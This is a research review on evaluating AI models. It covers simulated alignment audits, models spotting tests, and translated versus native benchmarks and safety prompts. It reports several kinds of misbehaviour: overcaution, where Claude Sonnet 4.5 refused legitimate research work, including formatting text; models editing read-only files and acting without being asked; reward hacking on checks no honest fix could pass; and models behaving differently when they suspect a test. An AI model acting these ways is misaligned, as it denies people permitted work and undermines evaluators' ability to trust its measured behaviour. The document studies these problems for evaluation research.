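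A shared trend over time could also produce much of the agreement. Leike reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google became more aligned during 2025. Any two tests that detect this improvement will score many older models below newer ones, and that wide spread raises their rank correlation, as it did for generated benchmarks.

The comparison has two further weaknesses. First, an OpenAI model judged the WildChat replies, some of which came from OpenAI models. Repeating the judging with o3 hardly changed the order of the 15 models (a correlation of 0.971), but o3 is also from OpenAI and may share any bias towards the company's models. Such a bias would distort the WildChat ranking, though it would more likely reduce the agreement with Petri than create it, unless the audit scores favoured the same models. Second, some points on Leike's chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred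 the models' names from their release dates.

### What ordinary traffic leaves out

A random sample of conversations is likely to miss rare failures. If a model fails once in every ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing a failure, while a service with 100 million conversations a day would average ten daily. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages and continues to use adversarial testing for such risks.

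A larger sample of conversations would include more rare situations, but not ones that have yet to arise. Last year's conversations don't show how a model would use tools it didn't have then, and few of them put the model in charge of a company's email while managers covered up a crime. An auditor can invent such situations before a model is released with new powers, when the developer most needs to know how it will behave.

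Invented scenarios also allow experiments. Using Petri, Anthropic placed models in fictional organisations where they came across evidence of wrongdoing, then changed one detail at a time. Models reported the wrongdoing to outsiders less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act or when the organisation's leaders weren't involved. Some tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as dumping clean water in the ocean. Real conversations seldom differ in only one detail, so it is harder to tell from them why a model acted as it did.

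Adversarial tests can also start from real events. After incidents with a long-running model used internally, OpenAI built tests from the failures it observed and found that improving the model on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. Prompts that forecast an average rate poorly can still help developers find and fix faults.

### Real beginnings, invented endings

Another approach combines the two. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real programming sessions, cut each one partway through and had an auditor continue it towards a chosen temptation. They ran 900 audits, testing three models in three situations. A judge compared the audits with other real sessions and picked the audit as more realistic 42% of the time. In the same comparison, it picked the untouched source sessions 43% of the time and audits that Petri's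 auditor invented from scratch 29% of the time.

A different model came out worst in each situation:

| Situation | Misbehaviour in 100 audits, range over three models | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague's login details are within reach | 1–6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| A file that needs editing is read-only | 87–94 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| The user only asks questions | 6–31 | Kimi K3 |

Only Kimi K3's position is clear, because it edited files without being asked in 31 sessions, compared with 15 for the next model. The gaps in the other two situations are small enough to be chance. The read-only result depended on what the models had been told. When Lim and Neo added an explicit rule against changing read-only files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped changing them completely, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 sessions.

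These rates can't be used to predict how often the models will misbehave at work, because the researchers chose the temptations and nobody knows how often they come up in programmers' work. The low figures for the colleague's login are especially uncertain, because in several of those audits the model never ran a command that would have revealed the login details and so had no chance to misuse them. Anthropic had the same problem when it made Petri's scenarios more realistic, because some models overlooked the opportunity to misbehave.

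## Do models behave differently when a test looks artificial?

Models usually refuse harmful requests more often when a note tells them they are in a safety test. It is much less clear that they behave better when a test merely looks artificial. When researchers made simulated tests more realistic, some models misbehaved more, some less and some about the same.

### From cue to behaviour

The worry about artificial tests is that items made for a test contain cues that real conversations lack, that models detect those cues, and that detecting them changes how the models behave.

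Each claim needs its own evidence. To show that the cues exist, researchers must compare tests with real conversations about the same task, because otherwise the two may differ only in topic. To show that models detect the cues, they must find that models distinguish tests from real use more accurately than chance. To show that detection changes behaviour, they need an experiment that changes whether the model believes it is being tested but keeps the request the same. Better behaviour in transcripts where models mention a test is not enough, because the most blatantly harmful requests may prompt both the remark and the refusal.

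Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain why. For models with fewer than five billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned the format or artificial-looking details, such as a mock website. For the larger models, with up to about 14 billion parameters, that share was about 60%, and about 35% of reasons involved recognising a known benchmark or working out the prompt's purpose. The stated reasons may not be the real ones. Format was also an easy clue, because some of the prompts were school mathematics problems compared with real chats.

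### How well do models spot tests?

Researchers usually measure how well a model detects tests by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to *EvalDetectBench*, the best of their nine models reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

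In September 2026, *EvalDetectBench* reported scores for 12 newer models on 746 transcripts, ranging from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The rise from the earlier 0.83 to 0.89 doesn't measure progress, because the transcripts changed and each model now got the questions that worked best for it. Using one fixed set of questions can lower a model's score by up to 0.08.

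A model can also score well at detecting tests by recognising their format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. On ordinary chat transcripts, 24 of the models scored above chance, and the best reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in Needham's study. The researchers then varied format and purpose independently, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test prompts looked casual. The best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 because it classified almost every benchmark-style prompt as a test, including the real requests.

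### Separating the task from the environment

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a way to compare tests with real use on the same tasks. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research if a company used them as research assistants. They built their tests on Petri, with a system prompt and tools that imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

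For a baseline, they used the institute's own Claude Code sessions. A model summarised the task in each session, and an auditor then simulated a new session on the same task. This gave three sets of transcripts:

| Set | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Staff sessions | Ordinary | Real |
| Re-created sessions | Ordinary | Simulated |
| Sabotage tests | High-stakes research | Simulated |

If a model can distinguish the re-created sessions from the staff sessions, it is detecting something in the simulated environment, such as an odd tool result. If it can identify only the sabotage tests, the clue is more likely to be the task.

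When models were shown one staff session and one re-created session, most picked out the simulation less often than they would have by guessing. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. All of the models were better at spotting the sabotage tests, and their reasoning often mentioned the high stakes. One flaw in the comparison is that Sonnet 4.5 had produced all the staff sessions, while each model judged simulations containing its own replies. Which model wrote a transcript affects how test-like it seems, so some of the differences may come from writing style.

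Making a simulation more realistic can't remove a clue that comes from the task itself. Few companies yet let a model run sensitive safety research unsupervised, so a well-informed model given such work has good reason to suspect a test. Souly and colleagues point out that this is less of a problem than it seems if the same task would arouse the same suspicion in real use, because the test would still represent that use. The argument fails once such work becomes routine and models stop suspecting that real tasks are tests.

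The institute confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models. A judge flagged a few cases, but people reviewed a sample and found only false alarms. The Opus 4.5 version mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but the institute couldn't read its private reasoning. These results are good evidence that the models don't sabotage research indiscriminately, but weaker evidence that they wouldn't do so when confident of escaping notice. Another evaluator faced with this problem declined to issue an alignment assessment, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

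Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 version also often refused to help with the research. The simulation does not fully explain this, because Sonnet 4.5 twice refused to help the institute's researchers with their actual work, once when they asked it to format the text of these scenarios.

### Making simulated tests more realistic

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to work from. They then had a judge compare simulated transcripts side by side with real ones. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge mistook the simulated transcript for the real one, and it would be 50% if the judge were guessing.

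Their tests measured cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, by giving Sonnet 4.5 a program to fix and a check that no honest fix could pass. The real materials raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% but didn't significantly change the rate of cheating. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic version, though the error margins were wide.

The same materials barely raised the win rate for a scenario in which a model could prevent its own shutdown. The rate stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the scenario, and then reached only 15.0%, or 19.3% with the materials added. Sonnet 4.5 was also suspicious of real conversations, and more so when they contained harmful requests. A low win rate can therefore reflect an unusual situation rather than a poor simulation.

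In September 2026, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two further methods. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts several versions of each move, a copy of the target criticises them, and the copy then picks the most realistic. The second method, DISH, runs the target inside the actual software that programmers use with it. These are the results of critique refinement on 149 of Petri's seed instructions:

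| Target | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, refined | Misbehaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

DISH raised the win rate on programming tasks from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. Combining the methods gave the highest rate for every target.

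Three models behaved worse in the refined tests (last column), which could be because they had recognised the ordinary tests as tests or because the refined tests put them in different situations. The refined tests' requests were less blatant, built up more gradually and ran for longer. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in the ordinary tests was drastic action that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the refined tests no longer contained the confrontations that provoked it. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests but went along with similar harm inside routine work. Both differences could arise without a model noticing that it was being tested. Because realism and content changed together, the source-by-model interaction here can't be attributed to awareness.

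For GPT-5.5, the refined tests also followed their instructions less closely. A judge's score for how well they kept to their intended purpose fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the gains in realism persisted among tests that stayed close to their instructions.

The realism figures come from models. A copy of the target criticised the moves, chose among them and judged the finished transcript, so some of the gain may reflect what that model rates as realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues checked their judge of stated awareness against human labels on 65 transcripts, but did not check the win rates or misbehaviour scores this way.

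They also repeated the institute's check on ordinary tasks, starting simulations from the first message of 50 real Claude Code sessions. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither method alone reached a 20% win rate. The near-chance results for the previous generation of models therefore may not hold for newer ones, although the two studies built their simulations differently.

### What the auditor has read

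An auditor's materials can change a score for reasons that have little to do with realism. In October 2026, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, gave Petri's auditor either nothing extra, a real codebase, or transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark. They used two auditors and two targets, with about 20 audits for each combination. Three judges scored misbehaviour from 1 to 10. These are the average scores for reward hacking:

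| Auditor | Target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Giving the auditor the transcripts raised the score in every row. The transcripts came with the benchmark's abstract, and the abstract alone produced most of the increase. The auditor probably learned from the abstract what kind of situation leads a model to cheat, rather than learning about the target from the transcripts. The increase disappeared when the researchers used Kissane's instructions for the same behaviour.

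The real codebase lowered the score wherever the score could fall. The judges also rated those audits as more realistic, so the result counts against the idea that realism uncovers hidden misconduct. Two possible explanations, which the experiment can't distinguish, are that the codebase tied the auditor to a less tempting situation and that the target cheats less when the work seems to matter.

Neither resource had a consistent effect on sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user, but the codebase reversed the targets' order when GPT-5.6 was the auditor. With no extra material, DeepSeek scored 5.7 and Grok 3.4. With the codebase, DeepSeek fell to 4.1 and Grok rose to 5.0. The 3.3-point difference between these changes is about three standard errors, calculated from the published intervals, but it is the most striking of several comparisons. With Grok as auditor, DeepSeek scored much higher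 than Grok both with and without the codebase. A ranking from an automated audit can therefore depend on which model ran the audit and what material that model was given.

### Telling models about the test, in six languages

The most direct way to study belief is to keep the request fixed and add a note about the setting. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, did this in October 2026 with 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Four open models answered each request under five conditions. Averaged over models and languages, the notes raised refusals by these amounts compared with no note:

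| Note before the request | Harmful requests (points) | Harmless requests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the product | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| An AI safety team reviews the logs | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A technical tag marks a safety test | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| This is a formal, scored safety test | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The explicit note raised refusals of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language. The refusal rate rose from 77.8% to 88.3% in English and from 75.0% to 89.4% in the Indian languages, so English no longer had the higher rate. For Qwen3-32B, the gap between English and Kannada shrank from 17 points to under 3, so a tester who used only openly labelled tests would have missed most of it. The ranking of the four models in English also changed, but models that swapped adjacent places were never more than four points apart.

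However, these models didn't have to recognise a test for themselves. The explicit note also warned that unsafe answers would count as failures, which is close to an instruction to refuse. Even the note about the safety team mentioned compliance with usage policies. The models may therefore have been following hints about the desired answer rather than behaving well because they were being observed.

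An experiment by Nayan and colleagues makes that explanation more plausible. Across 35 open models, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests was 18.0% with no added note. It fell to 13.2% when a note said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when a note said that the situation was real. If models were careful only under observation, the second note should have made them less careful. Both notes may draw attention to the consequences, though an unprompted assurance that something is real might also make a model suspicious.

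Models can also behave worse when a test looks artificial. Calling the situation hypothetical raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30 points, although the average across models barely changed. A scenario that looks like fiction could therefore overstate how often some models would cause harm in real use.

### When models mention the test

A model can write "this looks like a test" without acting on it. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracked the company's o3 model through part of its capabilities training, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%, but its rate of misconduct stayed high or rose in many of those tests. Sometimes o3 realized it would be graded but misjudged what the grader wanted.

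Experiments that manipulate models' awareness of being tested give mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which adding remarks about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, where suppressing internal signals linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more, though those signals may affect more than awareness of tests. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

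Part of the disagreement may come from grouping together different kinds of remarks about being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separated a model's remarks that the user was testing its ability from remarks that the user was testing its limits. Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it remarked that its ability was being tested. If the two kinds of remarks had large but opposite effects, an average over both could show almost no effect.

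The motive is also uncertain. A model might behave well in tests to hide its real aims or to give researchers the answer they seem to want. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* found that models trained to be more sycophantic became more sensitive to signs of a test. Its methods for examining a model's internals couldn't distinguish the two motives.

A model that doesn't mention being tested may still be aware of it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a harmless programming habit more often in tests than in real use. They then removed every detectable mention of testing from the models' reasoning. The models still used the habit more often in tests, by 7 points in one model and 65 in another. This shows that a model can act on awareness it doesn't state, but not how often ordinary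 models do so, because the researchers had trained these models to behave differently in tests.

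## Do translated benchmarks measure the same thing as native ones?

Translated and native benchmarks rank models in much the same order when they cover similar subjects, but they agree less when the native test asks about local facts. A translated test can go wrong because the translation is poor or because the original content does not suit the new language. One mistranslated word can make a physics question unanswerable, but a better translation can fix it because physics is the same in every country. However, even a flawless Estonian translation of a question about American law tests knowledge of American law.

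### How translation changes an item

Translationese arises when translators carry over the source language's word order, idioms or sentence structure. Barth and Rehm (2025) note in *Multilingual European Language Models* that it usually makes an evaluation worse but could help some models.

Translation can make an item easier by adding a grammatical clue to the answer. The benchmark Winogrande tests whether a model can work out which of two things a sentence refers to. In one item, people worry that wine will ruin the bed and the blanket, and the model must decide which of the two was not ruined. The English sentence contains no grammatical clue, but in Ukrainian "bed" is neuter and "blanket" is feminine, and an existing translation uses the neuter form of "was". A model can therefore choose "bed" by matching word endings. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026)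 replaces the verb with a form that lists every possible ending, but leaves the word for "ruined" in a form that doesn't agree with "blanket", so part of the clue may remain.

Other translations change the question. Existing Ukrainian versions of MMLU translated "lifespan" as "life cycle" and "aquatic organism" as "watery organism". They also translated the Roman numeral in the answer "Only I" as the Ukrainian pronoun for "I".

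Yukhymenko and colleagues trace many such faults to translating the question and its answer options separately. This is especially harmful in Hellaswag, where a model chooses the best ending for a short description. An ending translated on its own may no longer fit the grammar of the sentence it completes, so the right ending can look wrong.

A wrong answer to a translated item can result from a fault in the English original as well as from a bad translation. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats these as separate causes of lost accuracy.

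### Machine translation and human translation

In *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) compared human and machine translations of the same questions. They collected 500 questions in each of 31 languages, written by native speakers about topics of local interest. Human translators and Google Translate each translated the English questions into the other 30 languages. Eleven models answered half of the questions, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one.

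Machine translation lowered every model's average score, by between 0.4 and 5.8 points, but hardly changed the ranking (correlation 0.97). Three pairs of adjacent models swapped places, and the original scores within each pair had not differed significantly. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that poor translation made some questions unanswerable. Exact-match scoring may also have lowered scores where the translated answer key used unusual wording.

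Scores in some single languages changed more than the averages did. With machine translation, one model lost 22 points in one language, while scores in Russian, Swedish and Urdu were generally higher. A tester could use these machine translations to compare the models overall, but a developer using them to decide which language to improve could easily pick the wrong one.

Translation by a language model can have the opposite effect. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models that return a probability for each possible answer. The models answered the same items in English, in an existing human translation and in a new translation by a language model. These are their average accuracies:

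| Test | English | Human translation | Language model's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |

Accuracy was higher on the language model's translation than on the human translation in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was significant in 12. On Belebele, average accuracy outside English was 4.7 points lower than in English with the human translation, but only 1.1 points lower with the language model's.

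Du and colleagues conclude that tests translated by language models understate the loss, but that follows only if the human translations are the right standard. The models' translations may stay closer to English phrasing, which would make them easier for models that learned mostly from English. But they may also contain fewer mistakes than the human ones, which would make the smaller loss more accurate. Native speakers would have to examine the items that models got right in one version and wrong in the other to find out.

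The kind of machine translation probably explains much of the disagreement with *MultiLoKo*, which used Google Translate sentence by sentence. Across all of Du and colleagues' tests, models lost an average of 5.3 points on items that the datasets' makers had translated by machine, 4.1 on human translations and 0.6 on the language model's translations. The three groups contain different tasks and languages, so the comparison is only rough.

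Higher scores are also weak evidence of a better translation because a leaked answer raises them too. Yukhymenko and colleagues had a language model write several translations of each item, translating the question and options together, and then either merge the versions or rank and correct them. Four mid-sized models scored higher on the new translations than on existing ones, by an average of 3.4 points on Winogrande and 0.9 on MMLU, and the gains on two other tests fell in between. Comparing the texts gives more direct evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as judge, preferred the new Ukrainian version of MMLU for 8,750 questions and an older one for 2,016, with 3,276 ties.

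The new translations didn't help every model equally. On Ukrainian Winogrande, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 49.5% to 54.9%, while Gemma 3 12B fell from 61.9% to 58.0%, shrinking Gemma's lead from 12.4 points to 3.1. With 1,267 items, that change is about three standard errors, so the effect of the translation probably does depend on the model. Gemma may have relied on grammatical clues that the new version hides, although it gained 7 points on the new Romanian version.

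Professional translators still have an advantage over machine translation on some tests. All four models scored 0.7 to 3.5 points higher on a Bulgarian version of Winogrande that professionals had helped to translate than on a machine-translated version. But on Hellaswag and a set of science questions, the models scored higher on the machine-translated version.

People also translate better than language models into languages with little training text. For *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), raters scored translations of 100 medical documents into Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. Human translations averaged 4.53 out of 5 for medical accuracy and 4.33 for fluency, compared with 4.18 and 3.86 for a language model's.

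### Content from another country

For *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), annotators read 2,850 of MMLU's English questions and judged that 28% depended on knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions labelled with a culture, 86.5% were labelled Western, and of those labelled with a region, 64.5% were labelled North America. One subject, moral scenarios, consists entirely of questions that depend on such knowledge, and its instructions refer to moral standards in the US. Even a perfect Hindi translation of that subject would still test whether a model knows American moral standards.

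The researchers then ranked 14 models in each language. They compared the ranking on all the annotated questions with the rankings on two subsets, the culturally sensitive questions and the rest. An average of 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive questions, moving 7.3 places in total, compared with 3.4 models and 3.7 places on the rest.

Part of this contrast is due to sample size. The other questions make up 72% of the full sample, so their ranking would resemble the full ranking more closely whatever they were about. The sensitive questions also cover different subjects. Humanities account for 56% of them but 23% of the full sample, while science, technology and mathematics account for 3% of them and 33% of the full sample. A model that is better at history than at physics will therefore rank higher on the sensitive questions than on the full sample, even if culture has no effect.

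*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) removed the difference in size between the two sets by drawing equal numbers of culturally sensitive and other MMLU questions. The two resulting rankings of 29 models had a Kendall correlation of 0.91 to 0.94 in English and in five translations. The wide range of models partly explains this high correlation, but cultural sensitivity within MMLU still seems to affect rankings less than the first comparison suggests.

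Both comparisons stay within MMLU, so neither shows how models would do on questions written for speakers of the target language. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, a 2026 study of Icelandic, warns that translated tests may reward English-oriented reasoning and so overestimate ability in a small language. *MultiLoKo* allows a direct check because it has local questions in every language as well as human translations of the English ones. When Hupkes and Bogoychev averaged scores over languages, the 11 models ranked in the same order on both sets. Within a single language, a model's two scores differed by up to 22 points, but the differences went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Some of the differences may reflect how hard each group of writers made its questions. Tagalog, for example, came out as the second-easiest language, probably because its writers asked simpler questions.

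### Seven native tests and their translated substitutes

Thellmann and colleagues asked whether a translated test can replace a native one in the same language. They took translations of MMLU, about 2,800 questions per language, and paired them with native tests in Swedish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian and Danish. Six native sources gave seven pairs because one of them, INCLUDE, has separate exam questions in Estonian and Lithuanian.

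The Kendall correlations ranged from 0.89 for Skolprov, a set of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams, to 0.51 for SwedishFacts, which covers Swedish people and events. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.89 means that about 22 of the 406 pairs of models are in opposite order on the two tests, and 0.51 means that about 100 are. The same five models took the top five places on Skolprov and the translated test, but only one model was in the top three on both.

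Strong models tend to do well on every test, so even a high correlation doesn't show that two tests measure the same knowledge. The researchers therefore tested what they call incremental proxy validity, which is whether the translated score helps to predict a model's native score once its size and language proficiency are known. They measured proficiency with Belebele in the same language and fitted two regressions for each pair:

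baseline: native score predicted from log(number of parameters) and Belebele score

extended: native score predicted from the same two measures and the translated MMLU score

Suppose two models have the same size and the same Swedish reading score, but one scores higher on Swedish MMLU. If the translated test has incremental validity for Skolprov, that model should also tend to score higher on Skolprov.

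In the results below, R² is the share of the variation in native scores that a regression explains:

| Native test | Language | Kendall correlation | Baseline R² | Extended R² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | Swedish | 0.89 | 0.856 | 0.984 | Robust |
| Exam-ET (school exams) | Estonian | 0.88 | 0.954 | 0.979 | Robust |
| INCLUDE | Lithuanian | 0.87 | 0.890 | 0.965 | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz (a public broadcaster's quizzes) | Norwegian | 0.85 | 0.934 | 0.975 | Robust |
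| Citizenship and residence tests | Danish | 0.82 | 0.951 | 0.960 | Marginal |
| INCLUDE | Estonian | 0.72 | 0.818 | 0.877 | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | Swedish | 0.51 | 0.353 | 0.388 | Null |

A result was robust if the translated score significantly improved the prediction, the 95% interval for its coefficient excluded zero, and the coefficient stayed positive and significant when the researchers left out any one of 17 model families. A marginal result met the first condition but failed at least one of the others. In the null result, the improvement was not significant (p = 0.24) and the interval included zero.

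The Danish result was no longer significant when the Cohere, Llama or Qwen models were excluded, and the Estonian INCLUDE result was no longer significant when Qwen was excluded. Estonian INCLUDE has only 224 questions, so noise in the native scores may have weakened its results.

The increase in R² is hard to compare between tests because it depends on how much variation the baseline leaves unexplained. The increase was larger for SwedishFacts than for Exam-ET, even though the SwedishFacts result was null and the Exam-ET result was robust. The translated score explained 89% of the remaining variation for Skolprov, 53% for Exam-ET, 18% for the Danish tests and 5% for SwedishFacts.

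The two controls are imperfect because model size is a rough measure of strength and Belebele is itself a translated test. Translated MMLU might therefore improve the prediction by measuring general ability that the controls miss. When the researchers added each model's score on the English MMLU questions as a third control, the translated score still improved the prediction significantly for six of the seven pairs. The exception was again SwedishFacts (p = 0.09). Familiarity with MMLU's content in English therefore can't explain the whole pattern.

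SwedishFacts differs from the other tests in both content and format. About 98% of its questions depend on cultural or regional knowledge, and it is the only open-ended test, in which models write an answer instead of choosing one. Either difference could have caused the null result. The Danish tests suggest that local content matters, since they are multiple choice and about 95% local, and the translated score added little there. But about 86% of the NRK-Quiz questions are also local, and the result there was robust. Thellmann and colleagues therefore give more weight to how far the two tests overlap in subject than to the share of local questions. They would need multiple-choice questions about Swedish facts, or an open-ended test with little local content, to separate the effects of content and format.

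Translation quality may have affected all seven pairs. DeepL produced every translation, and most are from a collection where manual checks found error rates of up to 2.3%, according to Barth and Rehm. Better translations might raise some of the correlations, but MMLU would still have no questions about Swedish celebrities.

### Models trained on translated text

Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSynt/MT*, compared small models that had the same design and differed mainly in their training data. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using web pages written in the target language for some models and English web pages machine-translated into that language for others.

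On a broad set of benchmarks, many of them translated from English, the models trained on translated text scored about 15% higher than those trained on native text, averaged over Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. They needed only 28 billion tokens to match the native-text models' final score.

On two native Norwegian tests, NRK-Quiz and an idiom-completion test, models trained on native text led those trained on translated text throughout training. On two English question sets that people had localised into Norwegian by hand, the models trained on translated text led in the later stages of training.

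The English pages had passed a stricter quality filter than the native ones, so translation may not have contributed to the 15% gain. But quality alone can't easily explain the reversal, because models trained on generally better text should also have led on the idioms and quizzes. A more likely explanation is that English pages contain few Norwegian idioms or local facts but plenty about the subjects English benchmarks cover. Each model was trained only once, but the native-trained models led on both tests in both of Norway's written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk.

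The benchmarks also missed differences in fluency. Three Swedish models, each trained on the output of a different translation system, had almost the same benchmark scores. But when a language model judged how fluently such models continued a sentence, in Swedish and four other languages, those trained on better systems' translations did better. It judged all the translation-trained models at least as fluent as models trained on native text. But people more often preferred the native-trained models in five of the six languages with at least 20 comparisons, though the samples were small (Spanish had only 20).

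The two studies report results on NRK-Quiz that seem to conflict. Thellmann and colleagues found that it ranked models much as translated MMLU did, while Idahl and colleagues found that it favoured the models that did worse on mostly translated benchmarks. The choice of models probably explains the difference. The first study's models range from 360 million to 123 billion parameters, while the second study's are all the same size, which makes the effect of training data much easier to see. A developer choosing between two similar models for Norwegian users is making a comparison closer to the second study's and needs questions written in Norwegian about Norway.

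## Do translated safety prompts show how safe a model is in another language?

Translated safety prompts can show that a model gives harmful answers in another language that it refuses to give in English, but they don't reliably measure how safe the model is for people who speak that language. They leave out local harms that the English prompts don't cover. Scores also depend on how the English prompts were written, whether the model understood the translation, and how well the judge reads the language.

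### What translation keeps and loses

Translating a prompt into Korean usually preserves the request, such as one for help with fraud, but the banks, laws and officials in it may still be American, as in translated knowledge tests. A translated set also can't include harms that the people who wrote the English prompts never thought of. Choi and colleagues give the example of fraud involving *jeonse*, the lump-sum deposit that South Korean tenants pay.

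Some requests stop being harmful when they are translated. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that tested whether models would help violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The annotators of the Cantonese version judged the replies under Canadian law. The copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested whether models would help violate it.

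Two of the most widely used multilingual sets of safety prompts consist of translations. *All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced XSafety, which covers 14 safety scenarios in ten languages. MultiJail, which was translated by humans, has 315 prompts in each of ten languages. Every prompt appears in every language, so a tester can compare a model's answers to the same request across languages.

For the Aya Red-teaming dataset, people wrote harmful prompts directly in eight languages and labelled each harm "global" or "local". These prompts cover harms that translated prompts miss, but they have no counterparts in other languages. So if a model fails more often in one language than another, the prompts in that language may simply be harder.

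*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contains about 45,000 native, translated and localised items in 12 languages. The native items came largely from online forums and social media, and two safety classifiers helped select the harmful ones. For the rest, language models translated and adapted English prompts, and people corrected the results. In samples of 500 items, plain machine translation had an error rate of 71% in Bengali and 36% in Malay, compared with 12% and 3% for the full process.

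LinguaSafe could show whether models rank in the same order on native, translated and localised items, but it breaks down its main results by language and kind of harm, not by item origin. The differences between languages can't answer this either, because they could come from the models or from the items, which are not the same in each language. On a vulnerability scale where lower is safer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.9 in Thai and 28.3 in Hungarian. Qwen2.5-7B came sixth of nine models in English and first in Hungarian.

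XL-SafetyBench has a similar limitation, because each of its languages represents only one country. Its jailbreak test, which uses disguised harmful requests, has 450 native prompts for each of ten countries. Half of the 50 harm topics per country are the same everywhere and half are local. Grok 4.20 failed on 3.1% of the American prompts, the second-lowest rate of ten leading models, but on 48.2% of the Spanish ones, the fifth-lowest. Choi and colleagues can't separate the effect of the Spanish language from that of Spain. They also kept only prompts that had worked against one of three other models, which may have made the test harder for some models than for others.

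### English, translated and localised versions

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, October 2026) compared all three versions of the same requests. The study started with 200 English prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. A model replaced the harmful words in each prompt with labelled blanks, which left a harmless template that it could translate without refusing.

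It then filled the blanks in three ways. Generic harmful terms produced the translated version, and local groups, events or institutions produced the localised one. Harmless terms produced a control that a model should answer. Other models checked the results, which cover 60 languages. These are the failure rates of eight open models, with the share of harmless controls they refused:

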